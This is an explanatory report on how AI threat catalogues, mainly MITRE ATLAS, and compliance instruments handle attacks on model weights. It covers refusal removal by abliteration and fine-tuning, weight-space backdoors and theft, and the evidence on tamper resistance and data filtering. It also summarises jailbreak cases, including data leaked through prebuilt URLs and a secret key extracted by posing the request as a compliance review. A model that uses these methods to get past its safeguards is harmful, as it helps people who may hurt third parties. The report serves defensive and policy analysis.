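# Do AI threat taxonomies and compliance rules cover attacks on model weights?

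## What is an attack inside a model's weights, and what would it mean to cover one?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights, which determine what it writes in reply to any given input. Developers train the model by having it process examples while software adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve. In a 2024 report on protecting model weights, the American research organisation RAND used "weights" to mean all the parameters that a model learns in training.

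The finished weights are a file or set of files that someone can isolate and copy, and anyone with a copy can change it. By contrast, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) pointed out that a developer's techniques and know-how are scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

Companies and governments use catalogues of threats, certifiable standards, laws and commercial products to manage attacks on AI. Whether any of these covers an attack on a model's weights depends on how "attack on the weights" and "covers" are defined, and people use both terms loosely.

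### Weights, activations and trained refusals

When a user sends a prompt, software turns the text into numbers and passes them through the model's layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its weights and passes the result on. These intermediate results, called activations, are the model's internal representation of the prompt. The model computes new activations for each request using the same weights.

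After its first and longest round of training, a model will continue almost any text, including a request for bomb-making instructions. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of examples, partly so that it declines harmful requests. These refusals come from the same weights that produce the model's grammar and its knowledge of chemistry, rather than being stored in a particular place, and further training can undo them.

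Safeguards can also be removed by editing the weights directly. Refusal tends to go along with a recognisable signal in the activations, and a person who holds the weights can edit them to suppress that signal without full retraining. Practitioners call this abliteration, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration". According to a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, models stripped this way can perform measurably worse than the originals. "Safeguard removal" means either further training or direct editing.

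### A service and a file

Most people only use a model as a service. They type into an app, or their software sends requests through a programming interface (API), and the weights stay on the provider's computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a range of access, from models that no outsider can use, through apps and APIs, to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A model can move along this range. The Chinese company Moonshot AI offered its Kimi K3 as a service from July 16, 2026 and published the weights on July 27. Until the weights were published, Moonshot could have restricted or withdrawn the model, but afterward it could only stop serving its own copy.

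A hosted model is protected by its trained refusals and by safeguards the provider runs outside the model: filters on inputs and outputs, checks on who the customer is, and monitoring for abuse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) observes that a developer can publish such filters alongside the weights, but that whoever runs the model can trivially switch them off. A downloaded model is therefore protected at best by its trained refusals, which the holder can alter.

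Mistakes also become permanent once a model's weights are released. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but has no reliable way to reach copies people have already downloaded.

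### Attacks through the prompt and attacks through the weights

A little notation makes the border clear. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), a paper on fragile safety training, treats the model as a function f with weights θ, which takes a prompt x and returns a response y:

y = f_θ(x)

A prompt attacker can choose only the prompt x. In jailbreaking, the best-known example, the attacker searches for a wording that gets a harmful answer out of a model that would normally refuse. The attacker sees the responses, perhaps with some probabilities, and tries again. The attack doesn't change the weights θ, and a provider who notices it can retrain the model or add a filter.

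An attacker who holds a model's weights, θ, can replace them. Once the attacker has removed the refusals from the weights, they don't need clever wording to get an answer, only a plain request.

Representation-level attacks work on the activations, the values a model computes between its input x and its output y. They belong with attacks on weights, even though some leave the weights file unchanged and alter only what happens while the model runs. A service returns text but not activations, so an attacker can reach them only by running the model, which requires the weights. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) groups them the same way. It classes five of its eleven attacks as "input-space" and six as "model tampering", of which two act on activations and four on weights. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues,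 2026), a toolkit for testing how well models withstand modification, also defines tampering as a change to either weights or activations. Abliteration illustrates the connection, since suppressing a signal at run time has much the same effect as editing the weights to suppress it.

Two kinds of attack are hard to classify. In the first, an attacker uses the internals of a downloaded model to find a prompt that defeats it, then tries that prompt on a similar closed model. *Addition by Subtraction* counts attacks that exploit a model's internal gradients as "white-box", its term for attacks with access to the weights, while Che and colleagues put gradient-guided prompt search under input-space attacks. Their label seems better for the attack on the closed model, which still receives a prompt. The second kind uses a fine-tuning service, where a customer submits examples and the provider trains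 a customised model on them. This belongs with attacks through a service, because the customer changes the weights without having a copy of them and the provider can still inspect the examples or close the account.

### Four cases

"An attack on the weights" can describe very different situations. Four of them, lettered A to D, are enough to show where an instrument does and does not apply.

| Case | Who acts | Whose system does the actor break into? | Who bears the harm? |
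|---|---|---|---|
| A. A person strips the safeguards from a downloaded model and uses it privately | The owner of the copy | Nobody's | Third parties |
| B. An employee brings a stripped model into a company | An insider | Nobody's, though company rules may forbid it | The company and its customers |
| C. An intruder alters a company's own model | An outsider, or an insider exceeding their rights | The company's, or a supplier's | The company and its users |
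| D. An intruder steals a closed model's weights | An outsider, or an insider exceeding their rights | The developer's | The developer, then third parties |

In case A, the stripped model runs on hardware its user controls, with no account, no log and no provider who could cut off access. The Combating Terrorism Center's article reports a pilot benchmark in which Tech Against Terrorism put requests for help with terrorism to 27 models. The two deliberately stripped builds complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests, while 57 percent of responses across all 27 models were full refusals. The person in case A need not do the stripping. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, stress that one modified version, once shared, can reach a large number of users. They also note that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power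 and expertise to run and fine-tune, which for now concentrates the risk at the frontier among well-resourced actors.

Case B starts from the same file. Stripped versions circulate on the same public repositories as the originals, so an employee might pick one because it answers questions the approved model declines, or might not realise it is stripped. Nobody has broken in, but the company ends up running a model that behaves differently from the one it thinks it has. Something similar can happen without bad intent. Hossain and colleagues distinguish malicious tampering from accidental tampering, in which a team fine-tunes a model for some ordinary purpose and weakens its refusals as a side effect. Accidental tampering is not an attack, but customers may not notice the difference.

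In case C, the attacker wants the victim to keep using the model. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) assumes an attacker who can alter the weights file and substitute it for the original. This could be a malicious maintainer, someone who has taken over a publishing account, or someone who intercepts the download. The attacker never sees the victim's prompts or the model's answers afterwards, so the change has to work unattended. It doesn't have to affect refusals, since a hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions may be more useful to the attacker. Because the swap can happen at a supplier, a company can suffer case C without anyone entering its network.

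Case D is theft of the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented instance as of December 2025, though they doubted that current security would hold against the most capable attackers. Theft is easy to confuse with distillation, in which one model learns by imitating another's outputs. Distillation works through prompts and produces a model that resembles the original in some respects, whereas theft yields the original itself. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the three US agencies accused six China-based AI firms in September 2026 of using large-scale distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

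### Why case A is the odd one out

Information security usually assumes an owner with something to protect and an outsider who should not have access to it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), a design for facilities that could withstand the most advanced state attackers, has the usual aims of confidentiality, which means that no unauthorised person reads the weights, and integrity, which means that no unauthorised person changes them. Case D is a failure of confidentiality, and case C is a failure of integrity. Case B has no intruder, but it has an organisation with rules, a network and a reason to investigate.

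Case A fits none of this. The developer gave up confidentiality at release, and the published original is unchanged. The person who alters the copy owns it, or at least holds it lawfully, and has every permission on the machine where it runs. The people who may get hurt, such as the targets of a fraud or an attack planned with the model's help, have no connection to the model and no log to check. Under Bengio and colleagues' definitions, C and D are matters of security, meaning a system's resilience to interference such as cyberattacks and leaks, while A is a matter of safety, which includes harm through malicious misuse.

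A is arguably not an attack, and "misuse of one's own copy" describes it more exactly. People often modify open-weight models for good reasons, such as adapting them to a neglected language or to legal drafting, and safety researchers strip refusals to study how they fail. Bengio and colleagues concede that legitimate and malicious uses can be hard to tell apart once weights are public, and that it is unclear who should answer for a harmful modification. But the harm to third parties is the same whatever A is called, and that harm is the main reason people worry about safeguard removal.

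The distinction between intruding into a victim's system and misusing one's own copy also applies within case D. The theft is an intrusion, but everything the thief does afterwards looks like case A with a more capable model. An instrument can address the theft well without addressing the later misuse at all.

### Five degrees of coverage

A threat taxonomy gives defenders a shared list of attack methods, often with suggested countermeasures, for describing incidents and planning for them. A management-system standard sets out how an organisation should run its processes, and an auditor can certify that the organisation follows it. A law places duties on people and firms within a jurisdiction and sets penalties for breaching them. A security product detects or blocks particular events on systems its buyer controls.

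It would be unfair to fault a taxonomy for fining nobody. It would also be a mistake to read an entry in one as protection. Suppose a landlord gives new tenants a leaflet about burglary. It lists "former tenants who kept a key" among the risks, and its advice is to lock the door at night. The leaflet names the danger and does nothing about it, because the lock opens for the person with the key. "Covered" could mean any of five things, and the leaflet manages only the first:

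1. The instrument names the attack, under whatever label, clearly enough for a reader to recognise it.
2. The attack has its own entry, rather than a passing mention under some broader heading. For the landlord, this would be a page about old keys.
3. The instrument pairs the attack with a countermeasure that works against someone holding the weights. The landlord changes the locks.
4. Someone tests for it by carrying out the attack on the model in question and recording what happens. A locksmith tries the old keys.
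5. Someone with the power to do so enforces against it, by penalising the attacker or whoever neglected a duty to prevent it. The city fines landlords who leave the old locks in place.

These questions are separate, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to another. A law can punish the results of an attack without naming it, and a laboratory can test for an attack it cannot stop. The answers can also differ by case, so the claim that an instrument "covers model tampering" may be true for case C and false for case A.

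A test that only sends prompts doesn't meet the fourth degree, however thorough it is, because it examines the model as the developer left it. Che and colleagues noted that Meta didn't mention tampering attacks in its published accounts of safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3, both open-weight models.

Most of the difficulty lies in the third. Many sound countermeasures, such as restricting access, monitoring use and rolling back a bad release, assume that the developer still controls the model. Tse and colleagues built their framework largely around identifying such measures and replacing them for open-weight models. Hossain and colleagues draw a similar distinction among technical defences. Those that act while a customer fine-tunes a model, or repair it afterwards, need a provider in charge of the process. Only defences that the developer builds in before release come with the downloaded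 file.

A countermeasure works, and so meets the third degree in case A, if the holder cannot simply switch it off and getting past it takes substantial effort, skill or money. It need not make removal impossible. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make removing them difficult.

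## How easily are safeguards removed from open-weight models, and can developers prevent it?

In most of the open-weight models that researchers have tested, removing the refusals takes few resources and leaves the model's knowledge intact. Developers have no dependable way to prevent this. They can keep dangerous material out of the training data so that a model can provide less harmful information once its refusals are removed, but this works much better for some subjects than for others.

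### Why refusals come off

At any one layer, a model's activations are a list of thousands of numbers. A direction is a particular combination of those numbers rising or falling together. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that refusal in several open-weight chat models depended largely on one such direction. Isaac and Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, summarise the evidence that adding this direction could make a model refuse and erasing it could stop a model refusing. These effects indicate that the direction helps cause refusals rather than merely accompanying them.

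Safety training changes relatively little in a model. By the time developers teach it to refuse, it has already learned chemistry and can tell a question about explosives from a harmless one, so the training only has to connect that recognition to a refusal. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) suggests that when safety training mainly teaches a style of refusing, harmful requests line up along one compact axis in the model's activations. Someone who suppresses that axis breaks the connection but leaves most of the model unchanged, including whatever it needs to answer the question.

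Fine-tuning also removes safeguards, and it doesn't require locating the signal. According to Casper and colleagues, adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone even the best ordinary safety training within dozens of steps, each a small adjustment of the weights.

The single-direction account of refusal is probably too simple. Isaac and Gervais point to later studies in which simply erasing the direction made some models incoherent, and to others in which the features linked to refusal seemed to overlap with ordinary language ability. Another group found that training a model on extended refusals made its safeguards harder to remove by abliteration. How easily abliteration works therefore depends partly on how the developer trained the model to refuse, which gives developers some room for defence.

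### What a stripped model will do

A model that agrees to everything is not very dangerous if it has nothing useful to say. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, therefore measured knowledge and willingness separately and multiplied them:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions stand in for weapons knowledge but are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of 1,111 openly harmful requests that the model answers. The researchers generated these requests, and another model judged the replies. The safety gap is the difference in effective dangerous capability between the model with its safeguards removed and the original.

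The experiment covered two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3 from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. In the Llama family, accuracy on the biology questions rose with size from around 55 percent to around 85 percent, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Most of the original models answered fewer than 5 percent of the harmful requests, while the versions without safeguards answered up to 95 percent.

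The gap widens with scale because of the multiplication. Suppose compliance rose from 5 to 95 percent in both the smallest and the largest Llama. The small model's score would rise from about 0.03 to 0.52, and the large one's from about 0.04 to 0.81. A developer who tested the models only with their refusals intact would find them almost equally safe, and would see little sign that the larger one was more dangerous to release.

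The pattern deserves more weight than the exact values. Each question has four options, so guessing alone earns about 25 percent. Multiplying the two numbers also assumes that a model is as competent on harmful questions as on harmless ones, and Dombrowski and colleagues concede that their measure overstates the danger if models are less competent on harmful ones. Both model families are about two years old and had only ordinary safety training. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 was an exception to the pattern, because it complied much more often than the other models in its family before anyone altered it.

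Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies how terrorists use technology, covered more developers and newer models in its 2026 pilot. It collected nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and sorted them by whether the model refused. The prompts came from 26 of the 152 categories of terrorist misuse it had listed, and each gave a harmful purpose, a benign one or none. Around a third of the responses gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would return. In 15 percent, the model warned that the request was dangerous but answered it.

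The two builds in the sample with safeguards removed, both made by third parties, complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. That fits the safety-gap results, but two builds are very few, and at roughly 90 responses per model, the difference between them is about ten answers. The percentages also measure willingness to answer, and a model can comply but give a wrong answer. The testers asked each question once, with no follow-up and no jailbreak, so the figures for the models with intact safeguards are lower bounds on what a persistent user could get.

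In the pilot, changing only the stated reason for a request from causing harm to doing research raised the intact models' compliance from 17 to 42 percent. These models refused about 80 percent of prompts about explosives but complied with roughly two thirds of those about operational security and planning. Removing a model's safeguards therefore makes the most difference in areas where it would otherwise refuse. In some fields, there may be few working safeguards to remove. In a joint British and American evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K3, published by the US standards agency NIST, the model's intact safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits, meaning code that takes advantage of software flaws.

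### What removal costs the person doing it

Removing a model's safeguards is less of a concern for developers if it also makes the model much less capable. Dombrowski and colleagues tested for this loss with 100 harmless trivia questions. Models whose safeguards were removed by fine-tuning typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals, with smaller losses in larger models. Abliteration, which edits the model directly, caused almost no loss. However, the team could not apply it to the 405-billion-parameter Llama on its hardware, so this result only covers models of up to about 70 billion parameters.

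Isaac and Gervais considered the question from the perspective of security professionals, who sometimes want refusals removed because they block legitimate defensive work. They tested three small Qwen-2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, on 60 prompts: 30 authorised security tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, 20 general tasks and 10 harmful requests that no legitimate job would include. They ran the test under eleven conditions, four of which appear below. The direct interventions acted on activations while the model ran and left the weights file unchanged.

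| Version of the model | Security tasks (0 to 1) | General tasks (0 to 1) | Share of harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Random direction suppressed | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Refusal direction suppressed | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Fine-tuned on security tasks | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.13 |

Suppressing refusal hardly improved the models' performance on security tasks. The original models had refused only 17 percent of those tasks, so refusals were not the main limit on their performance. Suppression did increase the number of harmful requests they answered, from 3 in 30 to 14 in 30. Training on security tasks is a better way to improve a security assistant, since it nearly doubled the score with little increase in harmful answers. Suppressing several directions instead of one left harmful compliance at 10 percent, a further sign that "the refusal direction"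 is a rough description.

The best evidence of damage comes from an earlier run in the same study, and it is weak. On 26 of the prompts, suppressing refusal lowered the security scores of all three Qwen models, in the worst case from 0.51 to 0.39, while a fourth model, SmolLM2, improved slightly. But on the full set, the same intervention raised the scores of the two larger Qwen models. With so few prompts and simple rule-based scoring, a change of 0.1 in either direction may mean little. Removing safeguards can damage a model, but these measurements don't show that it does so reliably.

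The more serious doubt is whether these results hold at frontier scale. The experiments used models of at most 3 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion. Abliteration is less predictable at that size and often degrades the model. But researchers have run such experiments on Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, and fine-tuning seems to scale well. According to Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, Yong and colleagues reported in April 2026 that about $500 of fine-tuning had stripped the safeguards from Kimi K2.5, and that the model appeared to keep nearly all of its capabilities. This is a second-hand account of a single model. If it holds up, size mainly limits who can afford to run a stripped frontier model, and does much less to prevent someone from removing the safeguards.

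Nor does each user have to pay for the stripping, because thousands of stripped versions already circulate.

### Spreading safety through the model

If refusals are easy to remove because they sit in one place, developers could try spreading them out. Safety Pretraining attempts this by building safety into the first and longest round of training instead of adding it at the end. It released a series of versions of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, each trained on different data. One version learned only from text that classifiers had marked as safe. Others added unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary ones, tags marking harmful content, or example conversations containing refusals, and the last version combined all of these.

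Agnihotri and colleagues used this series to see which ingredients survive abliteration. They applied the same run-time edit to six of the versions and four widely used open models, then gave the ten originals and ten edited versions 100 prompts each, half harmful and half harmless. The team used ChatGPT-5 to classify each reply as a refusal or not. In an earlier comparison of several judges on ten of the prompts, it had agreed most closely with two human annotators.

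The version trained only on safe and rewritten text refused the largest share of harmful prompts before the edit, but lost many of those refusals afterwards. The standard SmolLM2's refusal rate also dropped sharply. The model trained with the combined recipe still refused most harmful prompts after the edit, and its refusal rate changed the least among the Safety Pretraining versions. A developer who looked only at refusal rates before the edit would have chosen the first version, although the combined recipe withstood the edit better.

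Among the widely used models, Llama-3.3 lost the most refusals and Qwen3 lost none. The team applied one fixed method to every model, so a different method might still remove Qwen3's safeguards. Earlier work had found the previous generation, Qwen-2.5, highly susceptible.

Resistance to one kind of edit may not carry over to others. Casper and colleagues are less encouraging about Safety Pretraining. They group it with efforts to filter training data for simple tendencies, such as toxicity or willingness to refuse, and judge that such filtering does not build durable safeguards. The two assessments are compatible if the combined recipe withstands a single edit to the activations but not further training. An attacker can choose either method, so a defence has to withstand both.

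### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to make the finished model resist modification. Some methods repeatedly tamper with the model during training and adjust it so that the tampering has less effect. Other methods try to erase dangerous knowledge the model has already acquired, which is called unlearning, or disrupt the activations that the knowledge depends on. Outside testers have generally defeated these defences within several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning, although designers often report resistance to thousands.

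Safeguards that resist removal for longer tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues think existing methods could improve somewhat, because they train against only a narrow range of attacks and usually start late in training. But they also say there may be a basic limit to how thoroughly any method can suppress what a model has already learned. Another proposal is to teach the model false information about hazardous procedures, so that it gives wrong instructions if its safeguards are removed. At present, the false beliefs don't generalise reliably, and changing one belief can alter others.

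### Leaving the dangerous material out

Restoring missing knowledge to a model takes different fine-tuning data than removing its refusals. Examples that remove refusals only have to show the model complying, since it can already produce the answers. To restore missing knowledge, the examples have to contain it, and there have to be enough of them for the model to learn the subject. Assembling those examples is hard for someone who wants the model's help because they lack that knowledge.

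Models acquire most of their core knowledge in the first round of training, and that knowledge is hard to remove later. This is the argument for filtering the training data beforehand. Casper and colleagues describe studies in which filtering substantially reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, and some filtered models resisted thousands of steps of adversarial fine-tuning. One team's filter needed less than 1 percent of the computing used to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents.

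Filtering has had mixed results, though, and an implementation for OpenAI's gpt-oss proved ineffective. Together, the studies suggest that removing an entire field of science or engineering lasts better than removing a niche topic within one. A plausible reason is that a model can work out a missing niche topic from related material, but researchers don't yet know how often dangerous abilities emerge from harmless text in this way. Removing a whole field, such as virology, also makes the model less useful to people who work in that field legitimately.

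Filtering comes closest to a countermeasure that works against someone who has the weights, because there is nothing in the model to switch off. It is less clear whether filtering imposes the substantial effort that the third degree of coverage requires. Casper and colleagues warn that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so the protection depends on how hard it is to obtain suitable training data, which nobody has measured well. A well-informed attacker with the data could also restore the knowledge once and share the resulting model.

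Users can also get around a gap in a model's knowledge without training it. In one experiment, a model ignorant of biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers supplied a text containing the answer, such as a textbook or scientific paper. Many models now search the web, so they may be able to find such a text themselves. Some unlearning methods blocked this, but tampering undid them. Ignorance may still make a model worse at searching, since human experts search their own field better than novices do, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

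### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of filtering

Filtering is difficult in computer security because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding it to exploit it. Moonshot tried filtering with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and from the environments in which the model practised tasks by trial and error, but kept general coding. Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

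On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model solved 81.0 percent of tasks, while a similar unfiltered version solved 90.5 percent. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the previous model, K3, had solved 33.3 percent. Filtering therefore reduced the improvement over K3 from about 57 percentage points to about 48, or by roughly a sixth.

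Most of the gain in hacking ability evidently came from something other than the material Moonshot removed, and general coding skill is the most likely source. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a version of K3 with much more training on top, so it began with whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. It is therefore a weaker test of filtering than a model trained on filtered data from the beginning would be.

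Whether Moonshot met its aim depends on which frontier it meant. In Moonshot's own results, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7 percent on the same test, so the cuts took K3.1 Pro from above that rival to below it. Moonshot says the best closed models remain ahead. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used different tests and got a less reassuring result. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the filtered model matched a closed Anthropic model from June 2026 on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. No open-weight model had reached that level before.

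The 9.5-point reduction also describes only the model as Moonshot trained it. It doesn't measure how quickly someone with the weights could regain those points by training the model on the missing material, which is the comparison that matters for an open release.

### Testing before release

In a pre-release tampering test, the developer, or an outside team working for it, attacks the model in the ways a hostile user could and then repeats the safety tests on the altered model. This can measure how much effort it takes to change the model's behaviour and what the changed model can do. The second measurement matters more for deciding whether to release the model. Fragile refusals are tolerable if the model without its safeguards offers little beyond what people can already get elsewhere, but if it offers a great deal more, good refusal scores don't justify releasing it.

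Developers rarely report testing for safeguard removal. Dombrowski and colleagues found in 2025 that Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published no safety tests of models with the safeguards removed. Casper and colleagues could name only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Judged by the fourth degree of coverage, such testing is possible but not yet normal practice.

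A developer can leave time for such work by offering the model as a service before publishing its weights. Moonshot opened K3.1 Pro to users on October 23 and planned to publish the weights by November 4, which gave it up to twelve days to watch how people used the model and change course. That is a short time to discover misuse, but long enough to run a tampering test if the developer has already prepared one.

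A successful test shows that a model's safeguards can be removed, but a failed one shows only that the particular attempt didn't work. Small changes in how an attacker trains the model or which examples they use can reverse the outcome. Attack methods also improve after a model is released, while its weights stay the same. Hossain and colleagues' TamperBench and the Safety Gap Toolkit make it easier to run a range of attacks, but Casper and colleagues say that no toolkit yet covers the full range. Researchers also disagree on whether to measure resistance in training steps, examples, computing power or effort. Until they settle on common methods, a developer could test only the attacks its safeguards were built to survive and then report that they survived tampering.

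## How does MITRE ATLAS classify attacks on model weights?

MITRE ATLAS, a widely used public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes safeguard removal in two entries but has no separate entry for it. The countermeasures in those two entries would do little to stop someone who already has the weights. ATLAS is much more useful against intruders who alter or steal a company's model, because nearly everything in it concerns attackers who want to get into or exploit a victim's systems.

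### How the catalogue works

MITRE is a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. Security teams use its ATT&CK catalogue to describe how hackers break into ordinary computer networks and what they do once inside. In 2020, MITRE started a counterpart for AI, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, or ATLAS.

ATLAS organises attacks into tactics and techniques. A tactic is an attacker's goal at a given stage, such as gaining access or avoiding detection. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, and some techniques have sub-techniques for particular variants. Every entry has an identifier. For example, LLM Jailbreak is AML.T0054, or T0054 for short. ATLAS also lists countermeasures, called mitigations, and links each one to the techniques it should help with. Each link has a short explanation, which usually shows what form of the attack MITRE had in mind.

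Release 2026.07 of the ATLAS data file (MITRE, 2026) contains 16 tactics, about 100 techniques and 37 mitigations, up from 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 26 mitigations in September 2025 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). Many of the new entries concern AI agents, which can use tools and act on a user's behalf.

ATLAS case studies show how techniques combine in real incidents and research exercises. One describes work by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The team searched for references to models whose publishers had deleted their accounts on Hugging Face, the main public repository for open-weight models. It then registered an abandoned account name and uploaded a malicious model to the old address. When someone deployed the model from that address, code in the model file gave the researchers remote control of the machine running it. ATLAS classifies the search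 as Reconnaissance, the upload as Resource Development, the disguise as Defense Evasion and the remote connection as Command and Control.

Since September 2025, ATLAS has also labeled techniques by maturity, based on how much evidence there is that anyone can use them. "Feasible" means that researchers have made the technique work in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" indicates stronger evidence, and "Realized", the strongest label, means that attackers have used the technique in practice. MITRE has added a filter that sorts techniques by this label.

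### Where safeguard removal appears

The LLM Jailbreak entry has the fuller of the two descriptions. MITRE defines a jailbreak by its result, which is that a language model ignores or overrides its safety behaviour and produces something it should withhold. The attacker can cause this with prompts or "by modifying model weights or safety mechanisms".

Most of the entry is about prompts. It lists nine common strategies, such as asking the model to play a role, hiding a request in code or a foreign language, and escalating gradually from innocent questions. It then covers software that searches for effective prompts automatically, including methods that need the model's weights to guide the search. After that, it covers changing the weights themselves, which according to the entry is possible with open models or when an attacker has gained full access to a closed one. The methods listed are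 fine-tuning, targeted editing, adding small trained components called adapters, and removing guardrails. The entry also mentions that people share the resulting "uncensored" models on public repositories.

This description is clear enough for a reader to recognise safeguard removal, so ATLAS meets the first degree of coverage. However, the entry cites the 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues as its source for "fine-tuning to reduce refusals", and that paper is about the refusal direction, not fine-tuning. The word "abliteration" appears only in the title of a linked tutorial. Someone who relied on the entry could easily confuse direct editing with fine-tuning.

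The second description is in the sub-technique Obtain Capabilities: Generative AI (T0016.002), which covers attackers who use a model as a tool against someone else. They may obtain a generative model to write phishing messages, create deepfakes or generate malicious commands, and they may run an open model on their own hardware. MITRE says some of these models are uncensored, either because someone has fine-tuned away their safeguards or because of "targeted manipulations to bypass refusal". It cites Arditi and colleagues again for the second method, this time describing their work correctly.

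This sub-technique comes closer to describing how a private user would use a stripped model. But it is mainly about obtaining one, and its examples are all steps an attacker might take in a campaign against an organisation. MITRE tags it as applying to enterprise systems rather than to generative AI. A person who wants a model's help with a biological weapon may not be attacking a computer system.

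ATLAS has a technique for harm to outsiders, called External Harms, with a sub-technique for harm to society. MITRE defines it as harm that attackers cause by abusing their access to "a victim system". It therefore doesn't cover someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer, where there is no victim system, even if they use the model's answers to harm others.

The catalogue's dates and citations show roughly when MITRE added this material. The LLM Jailbreak entry dates from October 2023, but its passage on weights cites work from 2024, so at least part of that passage is newer. The entry also cites a jailbreak paper from January 2026, so MITRE must have revised it since then. Its last recorded change was on May 27, 2026, but most of the catalogue has the same date, which suggests a general update. The sub-technique on generative AI dates from March 2025. Older comparisons may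 therefore no longer hold, including a June 2025 mapping that found adversarial fine-tuning missing from ATLAS.

### What a separate entry would change

The lack of a separate entry matters because ATLAS attaches maturity labels, countermeasures and case studies to entries. The label "Realized" applies to the whole LLM Jailbreak entry, so a reader can't tell from it whether attackers have used models with altered weights or only clever prompts.

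The same is true of the case studies. In one of the newest, researchers got around a rule that stopped ChatGPT from constructing web addresses. They gave it a list of ready-made addresses, each standing for a character in a particular position, and it leaked private data by opening the ones that spelled it out. In another, researchers got Claude to reveal a secret key by presenting the request as a compliance review and telling it to leave off the key's recognisable beginning. MITRE records both as LLM Jailbreak. If a gang of fraudsters removed the safeguards from an open-weight model to write its emails, an analyst would record that under the same technique. The companies in the first two examples could add a filter or retrain their models, but no developer could do either to the gang's copy.

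MITRE already makes this distinction for older kinds of AI. Craft Adversarial Data is a technique for fooling systems such as image classifiers with altered inputs. It has one sub-technique for attackers with full access to the model and another for attackers who can only send it queries. MITRE recommends keeping copies of the model out of reach of the first group and limiting the queries the second can send. LLM Jailbreak has no sub-techniques, so MITRE lists the same countermeasures for it whatever access the attacker has.

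ATLAS has entries as narrow as AI Agent Clickbait, which means designing web pages to trick AI agents into clicking on things. Safeguard removal, which has already been applied to thousands of published models, seems to merit an entry at least as much.

### Do the countermeasures work against someone with the weights?

MITRE links four countermeasures to LLM Jailbreak: guardrails, guidelines, alignment and red-teaming. All four can help a company whose chatbot faces hostile users, but they seem much less useful against an attacker who has downloaded the model and runs it themselves.

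Guardrails are checks outside the model, such as filters on requests and answers. MITRE says they can block harmful inputs that lead to a jailbreak, and its LLM Jailbreak entry recommends them as a defence. But whoever runs a downloaded model can switch them off, and the same entry lists removing guardrails as a way to produce an uncensored model.

Guidelines are written instructions given to the model with the user's request, usually in a system prompt. An instruction might be to refuse unsafe requests or stay on a particular subject. A private user writes the system prompt, so they can leave these instructions out or replace them with instructions to comply.

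Alignment means training the model to behave in line with certain values or policies. It is the only one of the four that comes with the weights, so someone who has them can't remove it just by changing a setting. Safeguard removal undoes this training. MITRE's description of alignment warns that fine-tuning can remove what a model has learned, and recommends testing the model again afterwards. Retesting helps catch accidental damage, but it doesn't stop someone from removing the refusals on purpose.

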